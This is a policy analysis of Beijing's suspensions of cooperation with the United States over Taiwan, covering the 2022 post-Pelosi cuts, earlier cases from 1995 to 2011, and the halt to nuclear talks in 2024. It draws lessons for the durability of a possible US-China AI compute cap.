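| Climate talks | Envoys in regular contact | November 2022, after the Bali meeting | About 3 |
| Defence policy talks | Last held September 2021 | 8–9 January 2024 | About 17 |
| Counternarcotics | Strained since 2020 | Working group met 30 January 2024 | About 18 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Last held December 2021 | 3–4 April 2024 | About 20 |
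| Theatre commanders' call | American requests unanswered since about September 2021 | 9 September 2024 | About 25 |
| Repatriation | Some progress in late 2021 | By mid-2024 | At most 23 |
| Legal assistance and transnational crime | In operation, extent unclear | Not in the summit readout | Unclear |

The US Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024) describes the January meeting as the first round of the defence policy talks since September 2021, so the real gap was 28 months. The maritime meetings had a similar gap, as their previous session was a video conference in December 2021 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

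Sources differ on whether the September 2024 contact between theatre commanders restored an existing channel. The Taipei Times (2024) reported Chinese authorities as saying that the commanders had spoken "for the first time", while The Washington Times called it the first such contact in more than two years. If the Chinese authorities were right, Beijing opened a new channel that month, and the 25 months measure the delay in opening it.

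Even a promise from both presidents took time to carry out. The defence officials met within two months of the summit, but the commanders did not speak for almost ten months. The commanders' call went ahead even though Beijing had halted arms-control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Defence officials met again in Beijing a few days later, and Shattuck writes that the military talks have continued under Trump's second administration.

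Delays this long would do more damage to a compute cap than to a yearly meeting. Defence officials who miss two rounds of talks can resume at the next, but inspectors shut out of a data centre for 17 months would have to work out afterwards what its chips had been used for. A large training run can finish in much less than 17 months.

### The price of return

The United States lifted sanctions on China's Institute of Forensic Science, almost certainly in exchange for the return of drug cooperation. In May 2020, it had put the institute, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security, on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. It cited the institute's alleged part in abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, called it "shocking" that the United States would sanction the institute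 while asking for help on fentanyl, according to FBC News' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023).

The United States took the institute off the list on 16 November 2023, the day after the Woodside summit. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), states only that a committee considered and approved a proposal, which requires a unanimous vote. It does not mention drugs. The White House left the institute out of its readout of the summit.

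Other officials spoke more openly about the reason. On the day of the removal, the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said that talks with China had made it clear that the listing was "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on the chemicals used to make fentanyl (South China Morning Post, *US-China relations*). In December, Matthew Axelrod, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a House subcommittee that the government had removed the institute "because it was an impediment to getting China's cooperation on fentanyl" (South China Morning Post, *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*). His colleague Thea Rozman Kendler said that human rights and the fentanyl crisis had both been factors in "a tough decision".

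These statements confirm that Washington removed the institute from the list to obtain cooperation. They do not show whether it did so to end the August 2022 suspension, and Beijing might have demanded the removal even if Pelosi had not visited Taiwan. China's Foreign Ministry had already complained that the listing "undermined the counter-narcotics cooperation", in a report that the Global Times (2023) quotes. Biden said after the summit that the cooperation was restarting "after many years of being on hold", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), although Beijing had formally suspended it only fifteen months earlier.

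The more worrying interpretation is that the suspension gave Beijing something to trade for concessions. It stopped drug cooperation because of Taiwan and resumed it after obtaining relief from a sanction unrelated to Taiwan. If a suspended compute cap worked the same way, China might readmit inspectors only after Washington removed a Chinese chipmaker from the Entity List, a concession that was not part of the original agreement.

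Chinese commentators described the removal as a correction, not as something given in exchange. Lü Xiang, a researcher at a state academy, told the Global Times that the United States was moving to "rectify its past errors". One would expect this disagreement from Oye's distinction between backscratching and blackmail.

In exchange, Washington got a working group and some early enforcement. The White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024) lists the group's tasks as coordinating police action, controlling precursor chemicals and pill presses, tracing criminal money and sharing information. Axelrod testified that some Chinese companies had stopped operating, but it was too early for measurable results.

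The removal was unpopular in Congress. Four Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, now vice president, demanded that the institute go back on the list, according to Senator Bill Hagerty's office (*Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*, 2023). Representative Cory Mills asked Axelrod whether a Chinese promise on climate change would also get Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, off the list. A president who had to make concessions to restore a suspended compute cap would face the same question, with more valuable technology at stake.

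American concessions are harder to identify in the case of the military channels. In 2023, Beijing blamed the lack of military talks partly on American sanctions against its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, which Washington refused to lift. China removed Li from office that October, and the talks resumed without any concession on the sanctions. By the American account, Biden also offered nothing new on Taiwan at Woodside and told Xi that American policy had not changed. The climate envoys also went back to work without any visible concession. Beijing therefore does not always demand something in return for restoring a channel, and it may have demanded more in the drug case because Washington could settle an old grievance.

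### Whether a formal agreement gave protection

Two of the eight channels rested on written agreements, and Beijing halted both anyway. The two governments signed the maritime agreement in January 1998, after a crisis in which China fired missiles near Taiwan and the United States sent aircraft carriers. It commits them to meet every year. The Pentagon said that canceling these meetings violated the memorandum that established them, but it could do nothing to enforce it.

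The PLA had also missed a planned video session in 2020. American officers accused it of not honouring the agreement, and the Chinese side replied that the Americans had tried to force a meeting before the two had settled an agenda. Either side can easily evade an obligation to meet in this way, because each can blame the other for a dispute over what to discuss.

The agreement on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters dates from 2000. In 2022, the Foreign Ministry suspended "cooperation" on the subject but left the agreement in force. Beijing therefore did not have to give notice of withdrawal, and it needed no new treaty when it wanted to cooperate again.

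International law may even offer a justification. Under the customary law of state responsibility, a government that has suffered a wrongful act may temporarily stop performing some of its obligations to the government responsible, to make it comply. Lawyers call such steps countermeasures, the word the ministry used in English. The ministry cited no legal rule, and Washington would deny that Pelosi's visit was wrongful. But if China suspended a compute cap over an arms sale, its lawyers could at least argue that the treaty permitted this, unless the text ruled it out.

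Having a written agreement did not bring a channel back sooner either. The maritime meetings, which had one, resumed three months after the defence policy talks. The agreement may have made it easier to resume on familiar terms. An American colonel at the April 2024 session said he was encouraged that the PLA was "honoring its commitments". But there are too few cases to be confident that the agreement helped.

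One military agreement still functioned during the suspension. In September 2022, a month after the cut, China's defence attaché briefed the Pentagon on Beijing's new white paper on Taiwan. The briefing was held at the Americans' request, under a 2014 memorandum on announcing major military activities. China may have kept to the memorandum this time because it wanted Washington to hear the message.

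### What was lost

Specialists worried most about an accident at sea or in the air. Christopher Twomey, who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told reporters that losing the channels "greatly reduces the ability of the two sides to de-conflict military forces". He spoke during the drills, when at least four American warships were east of Taiwan. The two militaries avoided a collision over the next two years, but that may have been luck.

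The available counts of dangerous encounters do not show whether suspending or resuming talks affected how often they happened. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the Pentagon had logged about 300 unprofessional and potentially dangerous incidents between September 2021 and October 2023, a period that began eleven months before the suspension. A senior American officer said in April 2024 that such encounters had become rarer in recent months but declined to say why. The decline began before the maritime meetings resumed, so those meetings cannot have caused it.

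Some military contact had also broken down before Pelosi's visit. The PLA cancelled a planned call between theatre commanders in July 2022, and since 2021 it had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests from the Pentagon, according to The Washington Times (2023). When Beijing announced in August that it was cancelling the commanders' talks, it had already been refusing to hold them. The clearest loss was about two rounds of each of the two yearly meetings.

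The law enforcement measures affected fewer people, but some of them severely. China has barred some American citizens from leaving the country and detained others. Three Americans were able to go home in late 2021, when a State Department official described Beijing as more willing to discuss such cases. The Diplomat expected the suspension to stop that progress. Biden gave Xi a list of names at Woodside but got "no agreement". Beijing had resisted American requests for years before the suspension, so it is impossible to tell how many of these people would have left sooner if the talks had continued.

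Climate specialists feared losing a channel with a good record. A 2014 deal between Xi and Barack Obama had helped prepare the way for the Paris agreement, and a US-China deal at the 2021 Glasgow conference had eased the negotiations there. Li Shuo, then at Greenpeace East Asia, thought visits to China by John Kerry, the American envoy, had shown "the value of engagement".

The visible effect of the suspension was delay. At Glasgow, the two governments announced a working group on climate action in the 2020s. Two years later, shortly before the Woodside summit, their climate envoys were still discussing how to put it into operation. The formal break lasted about three months, so it can explain only part of the delay. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how much more carbon either country emitted because of the break, since both set their energy policies mainly at home.

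The suspension of drug cooperation could have harmed the most people. In February 2023, halfway through the suspension, the White House drug policy director testified that nearly 107,000 Americans had died from drugs over the previous year (Gupta 2023, *Countering Illicit Fentanyl Trafficking*). China had shown earlier that it could affect the supply. By Biden's account, direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply after China tightened its controls in 2019. Traffickers then began making the drug elsewhere with Chinese chemicals and pill presses.

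That history also makes it hard to blame the suspension for the deaths. The rate of fatal overdoses involving fentanyl more than tripled between 2016 and 2021, while the two governments were still formally cooperating and Washington was complaining that China did too little. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, mentions a study in the journal *Science* that linked earlier Chinese interventions to a lasting disruption of the fentanyl trade. If that link is real, a more cooperative China could have saved lives in 2022 and 2023. But the loss depends on what Beijing would have done otherwise, and its cooperation in the two years before the suspension gives little reason to assume it would have done much.

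## How often Beijing has suspended cooperation, before and after 2022

Disputes over Taiwan led Beijing to interrupt contacts with Washington at least five times before Pelosi's visit, and twice more in 2024. None of these interruptions affected as many channels as the August 2022 measures, and some involved a single trip or meeting. But a compute cap would have to last many years, so it matters how often such interruptions happen and how long they go on.

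### What counts as a case

A case in this count is a government channel that Beijing publicly halted, cancelled or refused to use, citing harm to a core interest. Military drills, boycotts and sanctions on companies do not count by themselves because they do not close a channel, and neither do threats that Beijing did not carry out. Beijing did not yet use the term "core interest" with foreign governments in the 1990s, so for that decade the count includes disputes over matters it later listed as core interests.

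Most of the earlier cases come from Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report with a chronology from 1993 to 2014. Kan focused on the armed forces, so the count may omit civilian talks that Beijing halted. It may also omit minor cases between 2014 and Pelosi's visit. The count links the 1995 and 2007 cases to Taiwan based on Kan's account of why Beijing acted.

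Eight cases over Taiwan fit the rule:

| Start | Grievance | What Beijing halted or refused | Return | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | US visa for Taiwan's president | Rest of an air force commander's tour | Senior visit, August 1995 | About 3 |
| October 2007 | Arms sales | Maritime safety meeting, Hong Kong port calls | Maritime meeting, February 2008 | About 4 |
| October 2008 | Arms sales | Some military exchanges, nonproliferation talks | Defence policy talks, February 2009 | About 5 |
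| January 2010 | Arms sales | Some military exchanges, arms-control meetings | September 2010 to January 2011 | 8 to 11 |
| September 2011 | Arms sales | Two visits and two joint exercises | Senior defence talks, December 2011 | 2 to 3 |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Eight channels | November 2022 to September 2024 | 3 to 25 |
| July 2024 | Arms sales | Nuclear arms-control consultations | Unclear | Unclear |
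| November 2024 | Arms sales | One meeting of defence ministers | Other military talks continued | None |

### Partial breaks from 1995 to 2011

In May 1995, the commander of China's air force was touring the United States when the Clinton administration decided to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his alma mater, Cornell University. The commander went home five days early. The PLA then fired missiles into the East China Sea in July 1995 and into waters near two of Taiwan's ports in March 1996.

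Some contact and cooperation between the two militaries continued throughout the crisis. At the end of August 1995, the head of one of China's military regions went to Hawaii and met the US defence secretary. An American assistant secretary of defence was in China from 9 to 17 March 1996, while the missiles were landing near Taiwan, and he and a PLA general signed a memorandum on medical exchanges during the visit.

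The 2007 break was just as uneven. Washington notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan that September and November. Kan reports that Beijing responded by refusing to hold the annual maritime safety meeting due in October. In November it turned American warships away from Hong Kong, including two minesweepers trying to refuel before a storm and an aircraft carrier whose crew had planned to meet their families there for Thanksgiving. But when Defence Secretary Robert Gates visited Beijing early that month, China agreed to a telephone hotline that Washington had long wanted.

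After another notification on 3 October 2008, the PLA suspended some exchanges, and Beijing also halted talks on stopping the spread of weapons. David Sedney, a Pentagon official, tried and failed to restart the exchanges on a visit to Beijing in December. The US and Chinese navies then coordinated operations against pirates off Somalia. In February 2009 Sedney returned to Beijing for the defence policy talks, which he called "the best set of talks" he had experienced.

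Beijing was more explicit in 2010. The day after President Obama notified Congress of five arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing said it would postpone some military exchanges, postpone deputy-ministerial meetings on security and arms control, punish the American companies involved, and respond on international and regional problems. The results were milder. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, said in February that he knew of no ongoing military activity that had been cancelled. An American carrier visited Hong Kong the same month. The deputy secretary of state's meetings in Beijing were delayed from February to early March.

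The clearest loss was a visit by Gates, whom the PLA declined to host in June 2010. He went in January 2011 instead. Even in this case, Taiwan may not have been the only reason. South Korea had just announced that North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship, and Kan suggests that Beijing, which continued to support North Korea, could have found it useful to blame the arms sales for the refusal.

In September 2011, after another package, the PLA postponed a visit by the head of the US Pacific Command, a tour by the US Army Band, an anti-piracy drill and a medical rescue exercise. It hosted senior defence talks in Beijing within three months, the shortest break in the table. The postponed events took longer to resume. A Pacific commander visited in June 2012, the navies held their anti-piracy drill that September, and the band arrived in late October, thirteen months after the break began.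 The length of a suspension therefore depends a good deal on whether one measures to the first meeting or to the return of the suspended activities.

### Breaks that had nothing to do with Taiwan

On 7 May 1999, NATO forces led by the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, having mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply facility. Beijing suspended military contacts and kept the US Navy out of Hong Kong until September. Washington apologised and in July agreed to pay $4.5 million for the Chinese casualties. Senior defence talks resumed in January 2000, more than eight months after the bombing.

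The suspension was not complete even then. A Chinese delegation that included PLA officers was in the United States to discuss air traffic control, and it visited an air force base in California eleven days after the bombing. The 1999 suspension lasted about as long as the 2010 one over arms sales, although Chinese citizens had died in 1999. The length of a suspension does not seem to depend closely on how serious the grievance was.

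Washington has also suspended military contacts. It did so after the Tiananmen Square killings in June 1989 and did not renew them until November 1993, a longer gap than in any of the Taiwan cases with a known end. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and China held the American crew for 11 days, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted contacts with the PLA. The senior defence talks did not resume until late 2002. A compute cap would therefore also face some risk of suspension by Washington, possibly for reasons unrelated to Taiwan.

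### The nuclear consultations of 2023 and 2024

In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms, the closest parallel in the record to talks on limiting AI. Officials from the two countries had met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years, but they did not negotiate limits. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was "to address misperceptions and miscommunication, to avoid major surprises", according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*.

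Eight months later, on 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that there would be no second round for now. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024) records his reasons. He said the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, so Beijing had decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round. He added that China was ready to stay in touch on arms control, but that Washington "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions".

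This was a suspension in the strict sense, since Lin left open a return if a condition was met. But he did not say whether Washington would have to stop arms sales, reduce them or avoid new ones for a while, so Beijing could decide when the United States had done enough.

The Biden administration, by contrast, had a policy of keeping nuclear matters separate from other disputes with Beijing. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) calls this form of delinkage "compartmentalization". The State Department called China's halt to the arms talks "unfortunate" and accused China of following Russia in claiming that arms control could not proceed amid other bilateral disputes. It also said the decision increased the risk of an arms race.

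Several arms sales, worth a little over $1 billion in total, came between the first meeting and the halt. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists military electronics and support worth $300 million in December 2023 and $75 million in February 2024, then $300 million of fighter parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions in June. Congress also provided $2 billion in April to help finance arms for Taiwan.

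It is less certain that the sales caused the halt. Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, had told a Senate committee in March that Beijing was already declining follow-up meetings and had given no "substantive" response to American proposals for reducing risks. That was at least four months before China publicly blamed the sales. Lin gave that explanation when a Chinese news agency asked him about American complaints that China would not talk, and he may have been defending a decision Beijing had made for other reasons.

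Beijing had another possible reason. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had more than 500 operational nuclear warheads and would probably double that number by 2030, while the United States had about 3,700. A government that is behind and building quickly has little to gain from discussing its plans. But Washington had approved two of the four sales before Jenkins testified, so anger over Taiwan could also explain the early refusals, and probably both played a part.

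If Beijing did use Taiwan as an excuse, a compute cap faces a different risk. A Chinese government that no longer wanted the cap could wait for the next arms sale to Taiwan and cite it as the reason for leaving.

### The defence ministers in Laos

Four months later, in November 2024, Beijing declined one meeting between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, citing arms sales to Taiwan (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). The two had met in Singapore that summer, and the Pentagon had offered another meeting while both were in Laos for a gathering of Asian defence ministers. In late October, Washington had announced sales to Taiwan of radars and air defence systems worth up to about $2 billion.

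On 21 November, China confirmed why it had refused the meeting. The Chinese Ministry of National Defense said in *US responsible for failure of defense ministers' meeting at ADMM-Plus* (2024) that Washington could not damage China's core interests on Taiwan and still expect to talk to China's military "as if nothing has happened". That same afternoon, Dong spent about an hour with Japan's defence minister, who raised concerns about Chinese military activity, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Japan-China Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2024). Since Dong was willing to have a difficult conversation with Japan, the refusal was aimed at Washington.

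Dong's refusal to meet Austin over the October arms sales was oddly timed, because Xi had met Biden in Lima only days earlier, after those sales, and had discussed Taiwan with him. A senior American defence official told reporters he doubted that the Taiwan explanation was sincere, noting that Beijing had at various times also blamed sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan for not talking. He could not say whether a wider halt would follow, but none did, and the defence policy talks and maritime meetings continued after Trump took office.

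### Two provocations without a broad break

Beijing's contacts with the US military expanded after Newt Gingrich, as Speaker, visited Taiwan in April 1997. Chinese warships had just made their first port call on the American west coast. In May, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff visited China and spoke at the PLA's National Defence University. China's chief of general staff came to Washington in August and received a 19-gun salute. President Jiang Zemin followed in October, and in December the two sides held their first Defence Consultative Talks and initialled the maritime safety agreement, Kan records.

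Newt Gingrich in 1997 and Nancy Pelosi in 2022 both visited Taipei as Speaker of the US House. Beijing halted eight channels of cooperation with the United States after Pelosi's visit and none after Gingrich's, so the nature of the visit cannot explain the difference.

Beijing's responses to arms sales have varied in a similar way. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package, the largest ever and more than ten times the combined value of the four sales before the nuclear halt. By the end of the month, Beijing had sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten executives, and the PLA had held live-fire drills around Taiwan. These sanctions do Washington little harm, because American arms makers already cannot legally sell weapons to China.

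But Beijing announced no list of suspended channels like the one in 2022, and military talks continued. Xi received Trump in Beijing in May 2026, five months after the package. By September, American and Chinese officials were preparing a deal to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales to Taiwan* (2026). One person familiar with the preparations described China as cooperative and said it "is not hindering dialogue with the United States", although Beijing was also threatening to cancel that month's summit if Washington approved more arms sales to Taiwan.

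Each of the three arms packages from 2008 to 2011 led to a suspension. Kan notes that Presidents Bush and Obama tended to hold back pending sales and notify Congress of them all on one day. The largest package in history came after 2012 and did not bring a very broad suspension, which is a good reason to distrust any simple rule about what leads Beijing to suspend cooperation.

### Other governments

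Beijing has treated smaller countries more harshly, and for longer. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. The committee is independent of Norway's government, but Beijing froze high-level political contacts with Oslo and stopped negotiating a free trade agreement. It restored relations more than six years later, in December 2016, with a joint statement in which Norway's government said it attached importance to China's core interests and would not support actions that undermined them. Norway is not in the table because the dispute was about China's political system and not Taiwan, but it is the clearest case of Beijing holding out for a written concession on core interests.

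Lithuania angered Beijing in 2021 by letting Taiwan open an office in Vilnius. Shattuck recounts that China closed its embassy, boycotted Lithuanian goods and removed Lithuania from its customs system as a country of origin. It also put economic pressure on third countries, notably Germany, to get Lithuania to change its policy. Lithuania found other markets, and in 2026, after more than four years, Beijing agreed to partly restore its presence by reopening its mission under a chargé d'affaires, who ranks below an ambassador. This suggests that a country with alternatives can outlast Beijing's pressure, though Lithuania sold little to China to begin with.

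The Czech Republic's case falls outside the rule because China cancelled an order for pianos and some concerts by Czech orchestras, neither of which is a government channel. Shattuck thinks the pressure had little effect. Petr Pavel, then president-elect, later spoke to Taiwan's president by phone, and Czech legislators still travel regularly to Taipei.

In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. Beijing responded by advising its citizens not to travel to Japan, halting imports of Japanese seafood and postponing a meeting of Chinese, Japanese and South Korean culture ministers. Only the ministers' meeting was a government channel, but the response as a whole was far harsher than the one Washington faced over the arms package a month later. China's defence minister had met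 Japan's in November 2024 but refused to meet America's, whereas a year later Beijing was punishing Japan and preparing to receive Trump.

Individual cases like these are easy to pick selectively, so in a 2013 article the economists Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann studied exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They tested whether a country's exports fell after its leaders received the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. Their model estimated the normal level of trade from factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. Governments that trade little with China may feel freer to receive him, which could make the meetings appear to reduce exports more than they do. To account for this, Fuchs and Klann predicted meetings from the number of Tibet support groups in a country and the Dalai Lama's travel pattern.

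They found that exports fell after meetings with top leaders, but only in the years when Hu Jintao led China, from 2002, and the effect disappeared in the second year. The method is open to doubt because countries with many Tibet support groups may differ from others in ways that also affect trade. The result concerns lost exports rather than suspended channels, but it fits the American cases in that Beijing's punishments of the time mostly ended within about a year.

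### Frequency and length

There were eight cases between the start of 1995 and November 2026, or 2.5 per decade. Leaving out the two that affected only one trip or one meeting, in May 1995 and November 2024, there were six, or slightly under two per decade. Two to three per decade is a fair average, but the number varied widely, with one case in the ten years from 1995, four in the ten years from 2005 and three in the ten years from 2015.

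The cases also come in clusters. Four fall between October 2007 and September 2011, and three between August 2022 and November 2024, with a long quiet period before each cluster. Negotiators cannot know in advance how many cases a ten-year agreement will face. One signed at the start of 1996 would have faced none, and one signed at the start of 2007 would have faced four.

At this average rate, Beijing would suspend some form of cooperation over Taiwan about once every four or five years. That is much more often than the 1-in-21 yearly risk that was enough to undo the linked bargain in the invented example. But most suspensions left most channels open, so the comparison overstates the risk. Since the 1998 agreement on maritime safety meetings, Beijing has halted those meetings over Taiwan twice, in 2007 and 2022. It has halted talks on arms control or nonproliferation three times, in 2008,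 2010 and 2024, which is about once every eleven years.

Even a rate of one suspension in eleven years may understate the risk to a compute cap, because the two governments held no nuclear talks for much of that period and Beijing often had none to suspend. Inspections under a cap would be continuous, so Beijing could suspend them at any time.

Every Taiwan case before 2022 ended within a year, measured to the first major meeting. The shortest, in 2011, lasted under three months, and the longest, in 2010, lasted about eleven. Among the channels Beijing cut in August 2022, those with known return dates took between three and 25 months to resume. Recent breaks therefore seem to last longer, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one episode, which the balloon incident probably prolonged.

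### Quiet refusals, successful threats and false reasons

A count of announced cases leaves out the times when Beijing did not answer, as happened with the commanders' calls before August 2022 and the nuclear consultations before July 2024. Beijing can also downgrade a channel without closing it. Kan notes that an American official flew to Beijing for the defence policy talks in April 2011, but the PLA would call them only a "working-level" meeting. Including such cases would raise the frequency of suspensions. It would also lengthen them, since Beijing often began refusing before it announced a suspension.

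The count also misses threats that work, and Beijing's threat to cancel the September 2026 summit may be an example. The $14 billion arms package was still on hold at the end of that month, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Trump may have had his own reasons for holding it back, but the threat could have contributed.

The count may also be too high. There are grounds to suspect that in June 2010, July 2024 and November 2024 Beijing did not want to meet anyway and used Taiwan as an acceptable excuse. Excluding these cases would lower the number of suspensions attributed to Taiwan, but a partner that had lost its inspectors would face much the same problem whatever Beijing's motive.

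There is also no reliable count of provocations to compare with the suspensions. American officials approve arms for Taiwan in packages of very different sizes, and members of Congress visit often. Without a full list of these events and Beijing's response to each, nobody can work out the chance that a given sale or visit will lead to a suspension, though the record does support a rough rate of suspensions per decade.

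## Why Beijing suspends cooperation, and how it chooses what to suspend

Chinese officials say openly that cooperation depends on the state of the wider relationship. In January 2021, President Joe Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, said that the United States would not give ground in its disputes with China in exchange for progress on climate. Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that cooperation in specific areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". He added that nobody who interfered in China's domestic affairs should expect its support in other matters, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021).

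### Beijing's stated doctrine

Kerry was in Tianjin for climate talks that September when Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that Washington wanted climate work to be an oasis in the relationship. But if deserts surrounded it, Wang said, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). Kerry said he had answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, 2021). The next day Yang Jiechi, then the Communist Party's most senior foreign policy official, told Kerry that cooperation "must be two-way and mutually beneficial" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021).

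Beijing has applied the same reasoning to security. The Biden administration often called for "guardrails", or arrangements to stop a crisis from turning into a war. Zhao answered in July 2022 that the relationship already had them in the three joint communiqués, which are best known for what they say about Taiwan (The Diplomat, 2022). When Beijing halted the nuclear consultations in July 2024, it said arms sales to Taiwan had damaged "the political atmosphere" for arms control and that responsibility "fully lies with the US", DW reported.

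This position is more than an excuse, because if Chinese leaders sincerely believe that Washington broke its word on Taiwan, they have some reason to doubt its word on other subjects. But the position would justify halting every channel whenever Washington harmed a core interest, and Beijing has never done that. In August 2022 it halted eight channels and left trade talks alone. Explaining that choice requires looking at what Beijing gains from a suspension.

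### Four explanations

Beijing might suspend cooperation to show resolve at less risk than using force. It might want leverage, and so withhold something Washington values until Washington changes its conduct on Taiwan. It might be creating something to sell back, for whatever price it can get. Or it might be satisfying audiences at home who expect their government to respond to an insult. These motives can coexist, but they lead to different expectations:

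| Motive | Channels Beijing should cut | How the channels should return |
|---|---|---|
| Showing resolve | Visible ones that are easy to restart | Fairly soon, without a concession |
| Leverage | Those Washington values most | After Washington changes its conduct on Taiwan |
| Something to sell back | Those for which Washington would pay | After a concession on any subject |
| Audiences at home | Those that make news in China | Quietly, once public attention has moved on |

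Good evidence supports the first motive. Ketian Zhang's *China's Gambit* argues that Beijing coerces other governments when it has a strong need to look resolute and the economic cost is low, and that it prefers non-military tools when force would provoke a severe international backlash. Americans whom Scobell and colleagues interviewed about Pelosi's visit thought that both governments had wanted to avoid a clash. One noted that Beijing moved no aircraft near Pelosi's plane until she had taken off from Taiwan. In 2010 and 2011, Beijing cut military exchanges over arms sales to Taiwan but fired no missiles near the island.

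Refusing to talk can also be a signal. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, has written that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. But signalling poorly explains the length of the 2022 break, since Washington must have understood that Beijing was angry well before the 25 months of silence between theatre commanders ended.

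Beijing's desire for leverage better explains which channels it suspends. After China halted nuclear talks, Brian Hart, a China specialist at CSIS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that part of Beijing's goal was to tie Taiwan to "other issues that Washington views as important". Several of the Americans in the study by Scobell and colleagues believed that Beijing wrongly assumed a president could stop the Speaker from travelling, though some suspected "willful ignorance". If Chinese leaders thought Biden could have prevented the visit, it made sense to punish him by cutting the work he cared about.

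Biden apparently conceded nothing on Taiwan at Woodside, yet Beijing restored most of the channels. This is evidence against the idea that Beijing suspended them to gain leverage. It may have been trying to deter the next visit instead. Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 rather than in Taipei. But if Beijing's reaction influenced that choice of venue, the missiles and warships probably mattered more than the cancelled meetings.

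The removal of sanctions on China's Institute of Forensic Science is the best evidence that Beijing restores cooperation in exchange for concessions. When military talks resumed in December 2023, Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, suspected that Beijing might use them as a bargaining chip because Washington was "much more invested in dialogue" (Razdan, 2023, in *U.S.-China Military Dialogue Resumes for First Time in over a Year*). Yet Beijing restored most of the cooperation, including the military and climate channels, without any visible concession in return, and the military channels took about as long to return as the drug channel.

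The domestic-audience explanation is the hardest of the four to test, because outsiders cannot observe how Chinese leaders weigh public opinion. The timing offers some support for it, since Pelosi arrived two months before a Communist Party congress at which Xi was seeking a third term as leader, and climate contacts resumed the month after the congress. But the Bali summit that same month also gave both presidents an occasion to restart them. Beijing responded to the record arms package of December 2025 with drills and sanctions, which suggests that a government can look tough at home without closing channels.

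Beijing's own doctrine explains when the channels returned better than any of the four motives does. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) describe how Beijing repeatedly shuts military communications during a crisis, then negotiates new ones when it wants better relations. After the missile crisis of 1996, the two sides held talks on a telephone link between their presidents. Beijing agreed to a link between the defence ministries in February 2008, three months after it had turned American warships away from Hong Kong. If this pattern holds, a general decision by both leaders to ease tensions may do more to restore a channel than a concession on the suspended subject.

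### Whether Beijing cuts what costs Washington more

Leverage and low economic cost together suggest that Beijing suspends the cooperation whose loss hurts Washington more than it hurts China. Shattuck argues that Beijing understood this in 2022 and that the same thinking applies under Trump. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership has seen its deliberations, so the evidence for this rule is the pattern in what Beijing has chosen to suspend.

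Several of Beijing's choices fit this pattern, such as cutting work on drugs and climate, which Biden cared about, and sparing trade. The harm from ending drug cooperation was especially unequal, since China says it has no fentanyl abuse problem of its own, according to Brookings (2023). Still, *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*, by Zha Daojiong of Peking University, shows that Chinese police and courts have dealt with illegal fentanyl for years. Zha found few statistics on abuse, and one rare count recorded fourteen cases among drug users in Beijing between 2005 and 2009.

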